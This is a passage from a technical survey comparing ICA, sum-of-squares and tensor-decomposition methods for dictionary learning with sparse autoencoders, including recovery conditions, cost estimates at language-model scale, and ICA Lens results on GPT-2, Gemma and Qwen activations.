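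| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating minimization | Overcomplete, restricted isometry | d^(1/6), from a good start | Random sets of k | m² |
| Arora and colleagues, 2013, main theorem | Overcomplete, incoherent | min(√d/(μ log d), m^(2/5)) | Triples up to a constant times chance | m²/k² + mk² |
| Arora and colleagues, 2013, weaker assumptions | Overcomplete, incoherent | min(m^(1/4), d^(1/4 − ε/2)/√μ) | Pairs up to d^ε times chance | max(m²/k², md^(3/2)/(k²μ)) |
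| Arora and colleagues, 2014 | m not much above d, features affect distinct coordinates | d/(a power of log d) | Pairwise independent | Polynomial |
| Arora and colleagues, 2015 | m at most a constant times d, incoherent | √d/(μ log d) | Pairs within a constant factor of chance | mk per round |

Restricted isometry, in the third row, means that the directions in any small set are nearly perpendicular to one another. In these theorems, it is a weaker condition than incoherence.

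The value of μ matters as much as √d. For 16,384 random directions in 2304 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.12, so μ is about 6. With a constant of 1, the limit √d/(μ log d) is about 1. The theorems describe how k can grow with d, but their formulas are not very informative for a dictionary of this size.

### What this implies for sparse autoencoders

The refinement step of the 2015 algorithm closely resembles the training of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE also takes inner products of an activation with a list of directions, sets the small ones to zero and rebuilds the activation from the rest. Arora and colleagues analyse a version whose update uses ẑ instead of its sign, which makes it a gradient step on the squared reconstruction error. They prove that this version converges to a neighbourhood of the true dictionary under a slightly stronger condition on triples of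 features, with an extra projection step after each update. The result is a recovery guarantee for a simplified SAE that uses the same directions to encode and decode.

The guarantee holds only if each initial direction is close to a feature. In 2304 dimensions, 1/log d is 0.13, so if the constant were 1, each direction would have to start within about 7° of a feature. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Arora and colleagues note that random initialization often works in practice and list the reason as an open question. Their theorem also assumes values with mean zero, whereas many SAEs allow only non-negative ones.

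Good scores on the usual evaluations do not show that an SAE has overcome this problem. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random initial values. On several evaluations, these SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

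## Sum-of-squares methods

Most of the dictionary-learning guarantees above need an incoherent dictionary and a k below about √d. *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) gives a method that needs neither. Like the kurtosis search, it looks for unit vectors that maximize a polynomial, but it doesn't climb from a starting point, so it can't get stuck at false peaks. The computation it requires grows very quickly with the dimension.

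### Replacing a direction with a list of moments

Let P(u) be the average of ⟨x, u⟩^r over the activations, for some even order r. We want the unit vectors u at which P is largest. Maximizing a polynomial of degree four or more over the sphere is NP-hard in general.

We can instead search for a probability distribution over unit vectors. The average of P(u) is highest when the distribution puts all its weight on the maximizers of P. This average is linear in the distribution's moments of order r, such as E[u₁³u₂] when r = 4, so we get a linear objective by treating the moments as the unknowns.

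The difficulty is to make sure that the numbers really are the moments of some distribution. Nobody knows an efficient test for this, so sum-of-squares methods apply weaker tests. A pseudo-distribution of degree ℓ assigns a number Ẽ[q(u)] to every polynomial q of degree at most ℓ, and it must satisfy three conditions:

- Ẽ is linear, and Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[q(u)²] is never negative, for any q of degree at most ℓ/2.
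- Ẽ[(‖u‖² − 1)q(u)] = 0 for every q of degree at most ℓ − 2, which expresses that u has length 1.

The moments of any actual distribution on the sphere pass these tests. In the plane, the values Ẽ[u₁²] = Ẽ[u₂²] = 0.5 and Ẽ[u₁u₂] = 0.6 fail, because Ẽ[(u₁ − u₂)²] would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.2. Some lists of values pass every test up to degree ℓ even though no distribution has those moments. Raising ℓ excludes more of these lists.

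To check the second condition, we arrange the moments in a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to products of up to ℓ/2 coordinates. The condition holds exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. We can therefore find the best pseudo-distribution by solving a semidefinite program, which takes time d^(O(ℓ)).

### Reading off a direction

The program returns moments, and we still have to extract a feature from them. If the solution is the uniform distribution over the four tetrahedral features in three dimensions and their mirror images, the matrix Ẽ[uuᵀ] is one third of the identity, which does not favor any direction.

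We can break the tie by reweighting the distribution, giving each u weight proportional to ⟨v, u⟩² for some vector v. With v = (1, 2, 3), the features have 64%, 29%, 7% and 0% of the weight. With ⟨v, u⟩⁸ instead, the first feature has 96% of the weight, and the top eigenvector of the reweighted matrix is only 0.7° from it. The matrix Ẽ[⟨v, u⟩⁸uuᵀ] depends only on moments of order 10, so we can compute it the same way for a pseudo-distribution, even though there may be no distribution to reweight.

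Barak and colleagues multiply t independent random linear functions of u, with t proportional to log d, and use the square of the product as the weight. This succeeds when the weight is much larger at one feature than at all the others combined. As a rough example, take 16,384 nearly perpendicular features and nine functions with standard Gaussian coefficients. If all nine functions have absolute value at least 2 at some feature, its weight is at least 4⁹ = 262,144, while the other features have an average total weight of about 16,384. The chance that at least one feature meets this condition is about one in 73 million. The theorem allows such low odds because they shrink only polynomially in m, and each new attempt reuses the same moments. But nine functions already require moments of order 20.

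To find another feature, we add the constraint ⟨s, u⟩² ≤ 1 − γ, where γ is small, for each direction s found so far, and solve the program again. Unlike deflation, this leaves P unchanged, so errors don't build up.

### Proofs that carry over to pseudo-distributions

An ordinary proof that the maximizers lie near features deals with one vector u at a time, so it need not apply to a pseudo-distribution, which may not correspond to any set of vectors. The proof still applies if every step relies only on the fact that squares are nonnegative.

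For example, xy ≤ x²/2 + y²/2 holds for all numbers because the right side minus the left side is (x − y)²/2. Now let x and y be polynomials in u of degree at most ℓ/2. Since Ẽ[(x − y)²] ≥ 0, every pseudo-distribution of degree ℓ satisfies

Ẽ[xy] ≤ Ẽ[x²]/2 + Ẽ[y²]/2.

We can chain such steps. Applying the inequality to x² and xy gives x³y ≤ x⁴/2 + x²y²/2. Applying it again to x² and y² bounds the x²y² term and gives x³y ≤ 3x⁴/4 + y⁴/4. This is a sum-of-squares proof, so any pseudo-distribution of high enough degree satisfies its conclusion.

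The main inequality in the method compares u with all the features at once. Let σ be an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ, so that Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² ≤ σ for every unit vector u. If every ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² is at most 1 − ε, then

Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^r ≤ (1 − ε)^((r−2)/2) Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² ≤ σ(1 − ε)^((r−2)/2).

The sum on the left is at least 1 along a feature. Once r is large enough that the right side is well below 1, only directions close to a feature can reach a value near 1.

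This proof uses the maximum of the inner products, which is not a polynomial. Barak and colleagues replace it with a sum of high powers, which the largest term dominates, and then prove the new inequality by repeatedly applying xy ≤ x²/2 + y²/2. The exponents have to grow like log m, so the degree of the pseudo-distribution does too.

### The Barak–Kelner–Steurer theorem

The theorem requires the distribution of the coefficients to be "nice" at some even order r. After rescaling so that E[zᵢ^r] = 1 for every feature, this means:

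- Any other product of r coefficients, such as zᵢ²zⱼ^(r−2), has an average of at most τ.
- The average is zero if some feature appears in the product an odd number of times.
- E[zᵢ^(2r)] grows at most polynomially in d.

The same conditions must hold at lower even orders after a suitable rescaling. Independent random signs are enough for the second condition.

τ limits both how often features can be active and how strongly they can depend on each other. If all features have the same activation probability and active values of constant size, then at order four, E[zᵢ²zⱼ²] is the probability that feature j is active when feature i is. For independent features, τ is p, so k can be about τm. In the earlier example of 100 features that are each active half the time within one topic, τ is at least 0.5. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because if two features with Gaussian strengths are always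 active together, we can rotate their directions within their plane without changing the distribution of the activations.

The dictionary only has to satisfy the bound σ, and two features may be arbitrarily close to each other. When the directions form a tight frame, σ can be as small as m/d, which is about 7 for 16,384 features in 2304 dimensions. For random directions, σ has to be about (1 + √(m/d))², which is about 13 for the same numbers of features and dimensions.

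For given ε and σ, if the order r is high enough and τ is small enough, the algorithm outputs a set of directions that approximates the set of features with probability at least 0.9. Every feature has a squared inner product of at least 1 − ε with some output, and every output meets the same bound with some feature. Features closer together than this tolerance may share an output. Barak and colleagues point out that exact recovery is impossible under such weak assumptions.

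The running time depends on τ:

- If τ is a small constant, the time is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent of d grows like log m.
- If τ is at most d^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the time is polynomial. With m proportional to d, this allows k up to about d^(1−δ), well beyond √d.

The polynomial-time version weights the pseudo-distribution with activations instead of random vectors. An activation that contains feature i tends to have a much larger inner product with aᵢ than with an unrelated direction. Each such activation can separate feature i from the rest by a factor of about 1/τ, so the algorithm needs only about log m/log(1/τ) activations. For m = 16,384 features and τ = 0.006, that is about two, ignoring constants.

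Features of unequal strength are harder to recover. The basic method finds those with the largest weights. To find weaker ones, Barak and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the height that the solution must reach, but this again requires an incoherence condition.

### Why fourth moments are not enough

The method needs a higher order than four because of the cross terms between dependent coefficients. After the rescaling,

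E[⟨x, u⟩^r] = Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^r + cross terms,

where niceness keeps the cross terms between 0 and a multiple of τ. With more activations, the sample average of ⟨x, u⟩^r approaches the whole right side, cross terms included. ICA can subtract them because independence determines them from the covariance. If we don't know how the coefficients depend on one another, we don't know what to subtract.

The cross terms can easily outweigh the sum over features in most directions. At order four, with 16,384 random directions in 2304 dimensions, that sum averages only 0.009 over the sphere. Cross terms of 0.1 could create false peaks almost anywhere, so Barak and colleagues think a local search is unlikely to succeed. Their method relies solely on the fact that heights near 1 occur only near features.

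The direction with the largest sum of fourth powers of inner products with the features need not be a feature. For example, if seven unit-length features are each 45° from a direction u and 60° from one another, the sum is 7/4 = 1.75 at u but only 1.375 at each feature. With twentieth powers, the sum is about 0.007 at u and just over 1 at each feature.

The theorem of Barak and colleagues requires r of order (1/ε) log σ. For σ = 7 and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 20 with natural logarithms, but it leaves out a constant factor. The inequality in the previous subsection, σ(1 − ε)^((r−2)/2) < 1, holds only from r = 40 on, so the constant in that argument is at least about 2. Setting ε = 0.1 still allows an error of 18°. An error of 5° would require ε = 0.0076, for which the expression is about 256.

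Orders this high are far from practical. In 2304 dimensions, a symmetric tensor of order 20 has about 8 × 10⁴⁸ distinct entries. The theorem requires d^(O(r)) activations, which is about 10⁶⁷ if the exponent is r. Barak and colleagues write that the method's generality "comes at a steep cost of efficiency".

The sparsity condition is just as demanding. The paper's bound on the cross terms is τσ^r r^r, though according to the paper r^(r/2) could replace the last factor. Even then, keeping the bound below 0.1 for σ = 7 and r = 20 requires τ to be below about 10⁻³¹. If 100 of 16,384 independent features are active at once, τ is 0.006. So "a small constant fraction of features" describes how k can grow with d, and the proof does not cover dictionaries of realistic size, although the bound may be very loose.

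### Polynomial time at constant sparsity

Ma and colleagues removed the logarithm from the exponent of the running time, making it polynomial even when τ is constant. The earlier procedure needs moments of logarithmic order because it concentrates nearly all the weight on one feature. Theirs needs only a slight bias towards one feature, which is enough to separate one eigenvalue from the rest.

To create this bias, the algorithm draws a random Gaussian vector g and computes the top eigenvector of Ẽ[⟨g, u⟩uuᵀ]. If the features are orthogonal and equally weighted, they are the eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues proportional to ⟨g, aᵢ⟩. The probability that one eigenvalue is much larger than the others shrinks only polynomially in d.

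A pseudo-distribution can make this fail if its errors are small but consistent. If every vector in it is a feature plus the same small shift w, the shifts add up and w can dominate the matrix. Ma and colleagues prevent this by requiring every eigenvalue of Ẽ[uuᵀ] to be at most 1/m, which forces the solution to spread its weight evenly over the features. They compare this constraint to choosing the maximum-entropy distribution. For overlapping features, they apply the procedure to products of several copies of u, which are closer to perpendicular.

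The order of the moments is still about (1/ε) log σ for a general dictionary, but it can be lower if the directions are incoherent. When every pair has an inner product of at most ρ, one step of the proof requires σρ^(r/4) to be small. With σ = 7 and ρ = 0.12, the value found earlier for 16,384 random directions, this quantity is about 0.1 at r = 8. However, a symmetric tensor of order 8 in 2304 dimensions has 2 × 10²² distinct entries.

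### Algorithms for third- and fourth-order tensors

If the input tensor T is close enough to Σ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ, we can use sum-of-squares methods without measuring higher moments, because the program constructs substitutes for them from the fourth-order ones. Ma and colleagues' version of FOOBI works this way. When T has errors, we know the span of the aᵢaᵢᵀ only approximately, so their method requires only that the projection of uuᵀ onto the estimated span have squared length at least 1 − δ. A sum-of-squares proof shows that any uuᵀ satisfying this is approximately a multiple of a single aᵢaᵢᵀ.

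The same paper decomposes third-order tensors with up to about d^1.5 random directions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Applying this to activations would require coefficients with nonzero third cumulants.

Solving the semidefinite programs is the slow part of these methods. *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues, 2016) avoids this step by compressing the matrices that appear in sum-of-squares proofs into much smaller ones and computing their eigenvectors. The algorithm handles third-order tensors with up to about d^(4/3) random directions. Its running time for each feature is close to linear in the size of the tensor, but the errors in the tensor must be polynomially small in d.

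Schramm and Steurer (2017), in *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning*, allow much larger errors when the directions are perpendicular. If T has no errors, we can recover the features by contracting two of its indices with a random matrix and computing eigenvectors of the result. But an error tensor whose d²×d² flattening has norm ε can have norm ε√d or more when flattened to d³×d, and the error after contraction depends on this larger norm. In 2304 dimensions √d is 48, so even ε = 0.1 can be enough to hide the features. Before contracting T, Schramm and Steurer project it onto sets of tensors whose flattenings have bounded singular values or eigenvalues, which reduces the harmful part of the error while leaving the features nearly unchanged.

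Schramm and Steurer's algorithm can learn a dictionary of perpendicular features from fourth moments even when the coefficients are dependent. When all features are equally common, the probability that one is active given that another is active must be below some small constant. Order four is enough because σ = 1, so the sum Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴ is at most the largest ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² and can be close to 1 only when u is near a feature. The algorithm recovers 99% of the m features from about m³ activations, up to logarithmic factors, though they suspect that the number needed is closer to m². It fails when there are more features than dimensions (m > d).

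Hopkins, Schramm and Shi (2022), in *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, extended the approach to overcomplete dictionaries. Flattening T gives the span of the tensors aᵢ⊗aᵢ, and their algorithm derives from it the span of the tensors aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ. It looks for fully symmetric tensors of the form

a₁⊗a₁⊗c₁ + … + aₘ⊗aₘ⊗cₘ,

with arbitrary vectors cᵢ. Because of the symmetry, exchanging the last two indices changes nothing, so

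Σ aᵢ⊗(aᵢ⊗cᵢ − cᵢ⊗aᵢ) = 0.

The part of cᵢ along aᵢ cancels. If the remaining parts are linearly independent, they must all be zero, so every cᵢ is a multiple of aᵢ. A change of coordinates then reduces the problem to decomposing a third-order tensor with perpendicular components in d² dimensions, which the algorithm does with random contractions.

The independence condition holds for almost all dictionaries when m is well below d². Counting dimensions shows that it must fail once m exceeds d(d + 1)/3, which is 4 when d = 3 and about 1.77 million when d = 2304.

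The errors in T can be of order 1/log d in the norm of the flattened tensor if the dictionary is well conditioned. But the estimated features may be much less accurate than the tensor. The inner product between each recovered feature and its estimate is at least 1 − O(ε/η²)^(1/8), where η measures how far the dictionary is from violating the independence condition. To guarantee an inner product of 0.9, ε/η² must be about 10⁻⁸, ignoring the constant.

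In the table, "small constant" and "1/log d" refer to the norm of the error after flattening the tensor into a matrix. The running times leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Tensor order | Largest m | Directions | Error tolerated | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, third-order | 3 | About d^1.5 | Random | Small constant | Polynomial |
| Ma and colleagues, robust FOOBI | 4 | d²/10 | Slightly disturbed at random | Depends on conditioning | At least md²⁴ |
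| Hopkins and colleagues, 2016 | 3 | About d^(4/3) | Random | Polynomially small in d | About md^3.3 |
| Schramm and Steurer | 4 | d | Perpendicular | Small constant | d⁵, or d^4.4 with fast matrix multiplication |
| Hopkins, Schramm and Shi | 4 | Well below d² | Generic and well conditioned | About 1/log d | m²d³ |

The figure of md²⁴ is an estimate by Hopkins, Schramm and Shi, who assume a standard solver for the semidefinite programs.

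*Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, November 2026) uses a different approach. It gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition, a classical test for uniqueness from 1977. Bhaskara and colleagues had offered $100 for settling whether such an algorithm exists. The algorithm also works under the weaker Lovitz–Petrov condition, which for a symmetric fourth-order tensor requires the directions of every set of s ≥ 2 features to span at least (2s + 3)/4 dimensions. For s = 3, this rules out three features in a plane, which T cannot identify.

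Unlike Kruskal's condition, the Lovitz–Petrov condition is easy to check, so we could prove that a recovered dictionary is the only one of its size without assuming that its directions are generic. But the condition limits m to 2d − 2, which is 4,606 features in 2,304 dimensions, and the algorithm assumes that we know the tensor exactly.

### Running them at the size of a language model

None of these papers reports a run at the dimension of a language model. Hopkins, Schramm and Shi ran simulations with random directions, but only to compute η, with d around 10 and m around 100. In these simulations, η stayed above a constant when m was well below d², which supports their expectation that random dictionaries are well conditioned.

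The robust version of FOOBI is infeasible, since md²⁴ is about 10⁸⁵ operations for 16,384 features in 2304 dimensions. The spectral algorithms are much closer to practical. With ordinary matrix multiplication, the third-order algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues takes about md⁴ = 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, before constants and logarithmic factors. A modern graphics processor can do 10¹⁴ operations per second, so this would take less than two hours. The third-order tensor has about 2 billion distinct entries, or 8 GB.

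Accuracy is the larger problem for that algorithm. The algorithm guarantees an inner product of about 1 − √(m³/d⁴) with each feature. Here that is 0.6, or an angle of 53°, and the hidden logarithmic factors could make the guarantee meaningless. The guarantee also requires random directions and equal weights.

The fourth-order algorithm of Hopkins, Schramm and Shi would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or nine hours at the same rate. But it stores a basis of m vectors with d³ entries each, which takes about 800 TB.

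## What ICA has found in language-model activations

Ordinary ICA needs far less computation than sum-of-squares methods, so researchers have been able to run it on the activations of real language models. It returns at most d directions, but researchers can use it to check whether the most non-Gaussian directions in a layer correspond to recognisable features.

### Early comparisons with sparse autoencoders

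In a synthetic test from 2022, an SAE recovered nearly all of 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues then trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and compared them with ICA and other baselines (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023).

GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. ICA scored higher than the other baselines, which included random directions and the directions of greatest variance. SAE features scored higher than ICA components in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but the two were comparable in layer 4, and SAEs had little advantage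 over the baselines in the last layer.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute ICA's performance to kurtosis. The interference from many other features is roughly Gaussian, so a direction that represents a feature should stand out by its heavy tails. However, the correlation they measured between a feature's kurtosis and its interpretability score is weak, at 0.24 according to the paper's text and 0.15 according to its table.

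ICA was also given less data. In a comment under the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of the researchers wrote that they used 10 to 50 times less data for ICA than for the SAEs because they had no working ICA program for graphics processors. The researcher added that more data might not help much, because ICA can't learn an overcomplete basis and so can't learn rare features. The claim about rare features is too strong, since the limit of d applies to the number of directions, not to how often each feature is active.

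Other early results were mixed. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a 2023 post from the same project, reports that ICA directions were no more interpretable than individual neurons in one layer of Pythia-70M. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) reports interpretable ICA components in Llama 3.

### How ICA Lens fits its components

Liu and Han published the most detailed study in June 2026. They applied their method, ICA Lens, to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected activations at one million random token positions from a sample of the Pile, a large text dataset. By comparison, training one SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, took 4 to 16 billion tokens.

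The procedure for each layer is:

1. Divide every activation by its norm, then centre and whiten the results.
2. Run FastICA on all components together, keeping them perpendicular.
3. Accept the fit if every component has stopped moving, or if 95% of them have. In the second case, flag the rest as unstable.
4. Otherwise, halve the number of components and try again, stopping at 16.

A component counts as stable when its measured change in one step is below 10⁻⁴. Standard FastICA programs compute this change as one minus the absolute cosine between the old and new directions, so the threshold corresponds to an angle of about 0.8°.

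The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers met the criteria before any reduction in the number of components.

| Activations | Raw, all components stable | Normalized, all stable | Normalized, all or 95% stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Normalization clearly helps the algorithm converge, but convergence does not show that the components are accurate. With only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, sampling error must strongly affect the components, yet the algorithm still converged on nine layers. A stable component may still be a false peak of the kind described earlier.

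Some layers also have far fewer than d components. The 47 components that Liu and Han sampled from Gemma's layers after the embedding all have indices of 890 or lower. Indices that low would be extremely unlikely if each layer had 2,304 components, so the procedure probably produced 1,152 or fewer in most of these layers.

### Kurtosis along random, SAE and ICA directions

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of normalized activations in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen along ICA components, the directions of public SAEs, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, activations along the random directions were close to Gaussian. Kurtosis was higher along the SAE directions and highest along the ICA components. Among the 50 ICA components they inspected in each model, the median excess kurtosis was 23.5 for GPT-2, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen, with individual values ranging from −1.1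 to 298.

The high values for ICA are unsurprising, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The result for SAEs is more informative, because their training objective doesn't include kurtosis.

Liu and Han compare ICA and SAEs along different kinds of direction. They project the activations onto the direction that reads out a component for ICA, but onto the decoder direction for an SAE, along which the SAE adds the feature back when it reconstructs an activation. These directions differ when features overlap. In the earlier example with two features and diagonal noise, excess kurtosis was 0.75 along a feature but 13.5 in a direction that avoided the noise. Part of ICA's lead over SAEs may therefore come from this choice of directions.

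The component with a kurtosis of 298 responds to the word "after" in GPT-2's first layer. With the component scaled to variance 1, its scores on two test sentences containing the word were about −22.5. If tokens with scores of that size accounted for its whole fourth moment, they would make up about one token in 850 and contribute about 60% of the component's variance. So ICA can find a rare feature, although the component probably also contains parts of other features.

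### What high kurtosis along SAE directions implies

Sparse features would produce high kurtosis along SAE directions if the SAE had found them, whether or not they were in superposition. If GPT-2 had exactly 768 perpendicular, independent features, each with variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 100, a random direction would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.4. The contrast between SAE directions and random ones therefore doesn't show that m is greater than d.

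High kurtosis also doesn't show that an SAE direction is a feature. In the earlier example, when a parent feature and its child had constant strengths, kurtosis was highest in directions that matched neither. And a direction can have high kurtosis without being at a peak.

A more direct test, which Liu and Han did not run, would start a kurtosis search at each SAE direction and measure how far the search moves. For 16,384 random features of equal weight in 2304 dimensions, the peaks of the fourth cumulant should be about 0.3° from the features. A much larger movement would suggest that the SAE direction is wrong, or that the features are too dependent or too unequal in weight for the search to work.

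### Can people interpret the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, and expert annotators tried to label them by looking at the text on which each component scored highest, proposing a label, and testing it with new sentences. For example, replacing "after" with "when" in one sentence changed the "after" component's score from −22.4 to −1.0. A component for gaming language scored 21.5 on a sentence about game tactics and 0.2 on a similarly worded sentence about a dinner.

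The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The most common kinds were components for particular words (54) and short phrases (33). A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6.

Annotators were less confident in labeling components with low kurtosis. Of the 150 components, ten have an excess kurtosis below 2. Only one of those received a high-confidence label, and six received no usable label. Of the other 140, 126 received high-confidence labels. ICA may have returned the low-kurtosis components only because it had to return the requested number. However, the annotators could see each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their confidence. The audit also didn't include random directions or SAE features for comparison, so it doesn't show that ICA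 components are easier to interpret than either.

### Kurtosis and context

Many high-kurtosis components respond to a single token, while components that depend on more text tend to have lower kurtosis. Liu and Han measured how much text a component depends on, which they call its effective receptive field. They took about 20 examples on which the component was strongly active and shortened each to its last 1 to 11 tokens. The effective receptive field is the average number of tokens needed for the component to be among the 15 strongest again, with the same sign.

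| GPT-2 component | Tokens needed | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
| Scientific citations | 2.0 | 33 |
| Gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 7.7 | 23 |

Across all components, the rank correlation between kurtosis and receptive field was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Part of this correlation may come from how receptive field is defined, because a component with heavy tails reaches higher scores and can therefore lose more of its response and still rank among the top 15.

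Even so, the pattern means that a search relying on kurtosis would tend to find features for words and punctuation first. Features for the topic or purpose of a text may be more interesting, but they are likely to have lower peaks and need more data to find.

### How ICA components compare with SAE features

Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. In one, sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a category, such as world news, from only a few components. ICA performed about as well as public SAEs and better than the directions of greatest variance. In Gemma's layer 12, it also did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

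The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the components most associated with a category to zero and measures how much more this changes the output of that category's classifier than the outputs of the others. Liu and Han found that ICA did better than public SAEs when they removed a small or medium number of components, but that SAEs did as well or sometimes better when they removed more. Removing 500 components takes away a much larger share of an ICA basis than of an SAE dictionary.

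Neither test measures whether a direction is a true feature. A component that mixes several features of world news could score well on both. Liu and Han also cite Chanin's warning in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that the perturbation test can be sensitive to its settings.

They then found the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to each ICA component. Among the components they had labelled, this similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.75, with a median of about 0.43 (an angle of about 65°) in all three models. With 16,384 random directions in 2304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.085. Most ICA components are therefore related to some SAE feature, but the least similar ones match no better than chance.

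A cosine of 0.43 is too low for both methods to have found the same feature accurately. If there are more than d features, we should expect ICA to make errors, but those errors wouldn't show that the SAE directions are correct.

In a sentence about a visit to a bank, the strongest SAE features in GPT-2 mostly peaked at one token or a short span, while one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This component could represent a single feature for finance or a mixture of features for words that tend to occur together.

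### What ICA Lens leaves open

ICA Lens uses the function log cosh s rather than maximizing kurtosis directly, so the theorems about peaks of T don't apply to its components. This function is close to s²/2 for small s and to |s| − 0.69 for large s. A projection of 22 therefore contributes about 21 to the sum of log cosh, compared with 234,000 to the sum of fourth powers.

The true features of the three models are also unknown, so human labels and benchmark scores can't establish that a component is a correct feature direction. Each fit gives at most d components, so the study can't estimate m.

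Liu and Han name overcomplete ICA as a possible next step and cite the semidefinite method of Podosinnikova and colleagues. Another route, described on ICA Lens' *Future projects* page, is to fit ordinary ICA to several kinds of text and combine the components. This could work if each kind of text uses no more than d features and those features are independent. Liu's Hugging Face page already lists a fit of a Qwen 3.5 2B model. The fit's name refers to UltraChat, a collection of conversations, so a first comparison between two kinds of text should be possible.

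### Tests with known features

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of overcomplete ICA or tensor decomposition on language-model activations, or on the synthetic data with known feature directions that researchers use to evaluate SAEs. The simulations described earlier also used known directions, but they were not designed to resemble language models.

Synthetic tests show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct data well without recovering the underlying features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of two settings.

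Fourth-order methods could be tried on the same data. If the coefficients are independent, T determines the 3,200 directions, since the generic limit in 100 dimensions is about 44,000. The subspace power method can handle up to 4,950 directions. After removing duplicate rows and columns, the flattened tensor would have about 25 million entries, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. A plain kurtosis search would be harder, because by the earlier formula the kurtosis along a feature is only about 1.9 times that along a random direction.

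*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses synthetic data that suit a kurtosis search better, with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, all active independently and with equal probability. The kurtosis along a feature should be about 42 times that along a random direction for the smallest dictionary and 15 times for the largest. A search that failed on these data would be unlikely to work on a language model.

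*SynthSAEBench* (2026), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides more realistic data. Its standard version has 16,384 features, many arranged in parent-child hierarchies. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses a 768-dimensional version with activation probabilities from 0.0005 to 0.4. If all features had Gaussian active values of equal variance, the rarest would have about 1/480 the weight of the most common. By the earlier formula, a feature that rare loses its peak if its inner product with the most common one exceeds about 0.018. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have inner products twice that size, so a plain kurtosis search would probably miss many rare features in this benchmark, even if parent and child features were independent.

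## How the conditions compare with estimates for language models

Even without tests of overcomplete methods on language models, we can compare the conditions these methods need with existing measurements. Most of these measurements describe SAE entries, which may not be the model's own features.

### Number of features

Methods that flatten T can recover at most d(d + 1)/2 features, or about 2.66 million when d = 2304. Two recent collections of SAEs cover models of several widths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million entries, trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs with up to 131,072 entries for seven models. L0 in the table is the average number of entries active on one token.

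| Model | d | √d | d(d + 1)/2 | Largest dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 25 | 205,120 | About 1 million | 10–150 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 34 | 664,128 | About 1 million | 10–150 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 51 | 3.3 million | About 1 million | 10–150 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 73 | 14.5 million | About 1 million | 10–150 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 45 | 2.1 million | 131,072 | 50 or 100 |
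| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64 | 8.4 million | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 72 | 13.1 million | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |

The largest dictionary is above the limit for the two smallest Gemma models and below it for the rest. If every entry were a separate feature, a kurtosis search would also work poorly on the small models. The earlier formula for random directions would give a kurtosis along a feature only 1.1 times that along a random direction in Gemma 3 270M and 1.4 times in Gemma 3 1B, compared with about 77 times in Qwen3-8B.

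Some dictionaries from 2024 were much larger. OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither company has published the width d of its model. The larger dictionary would have more than d(d + 1)/2 entries if d were below about 8,200.

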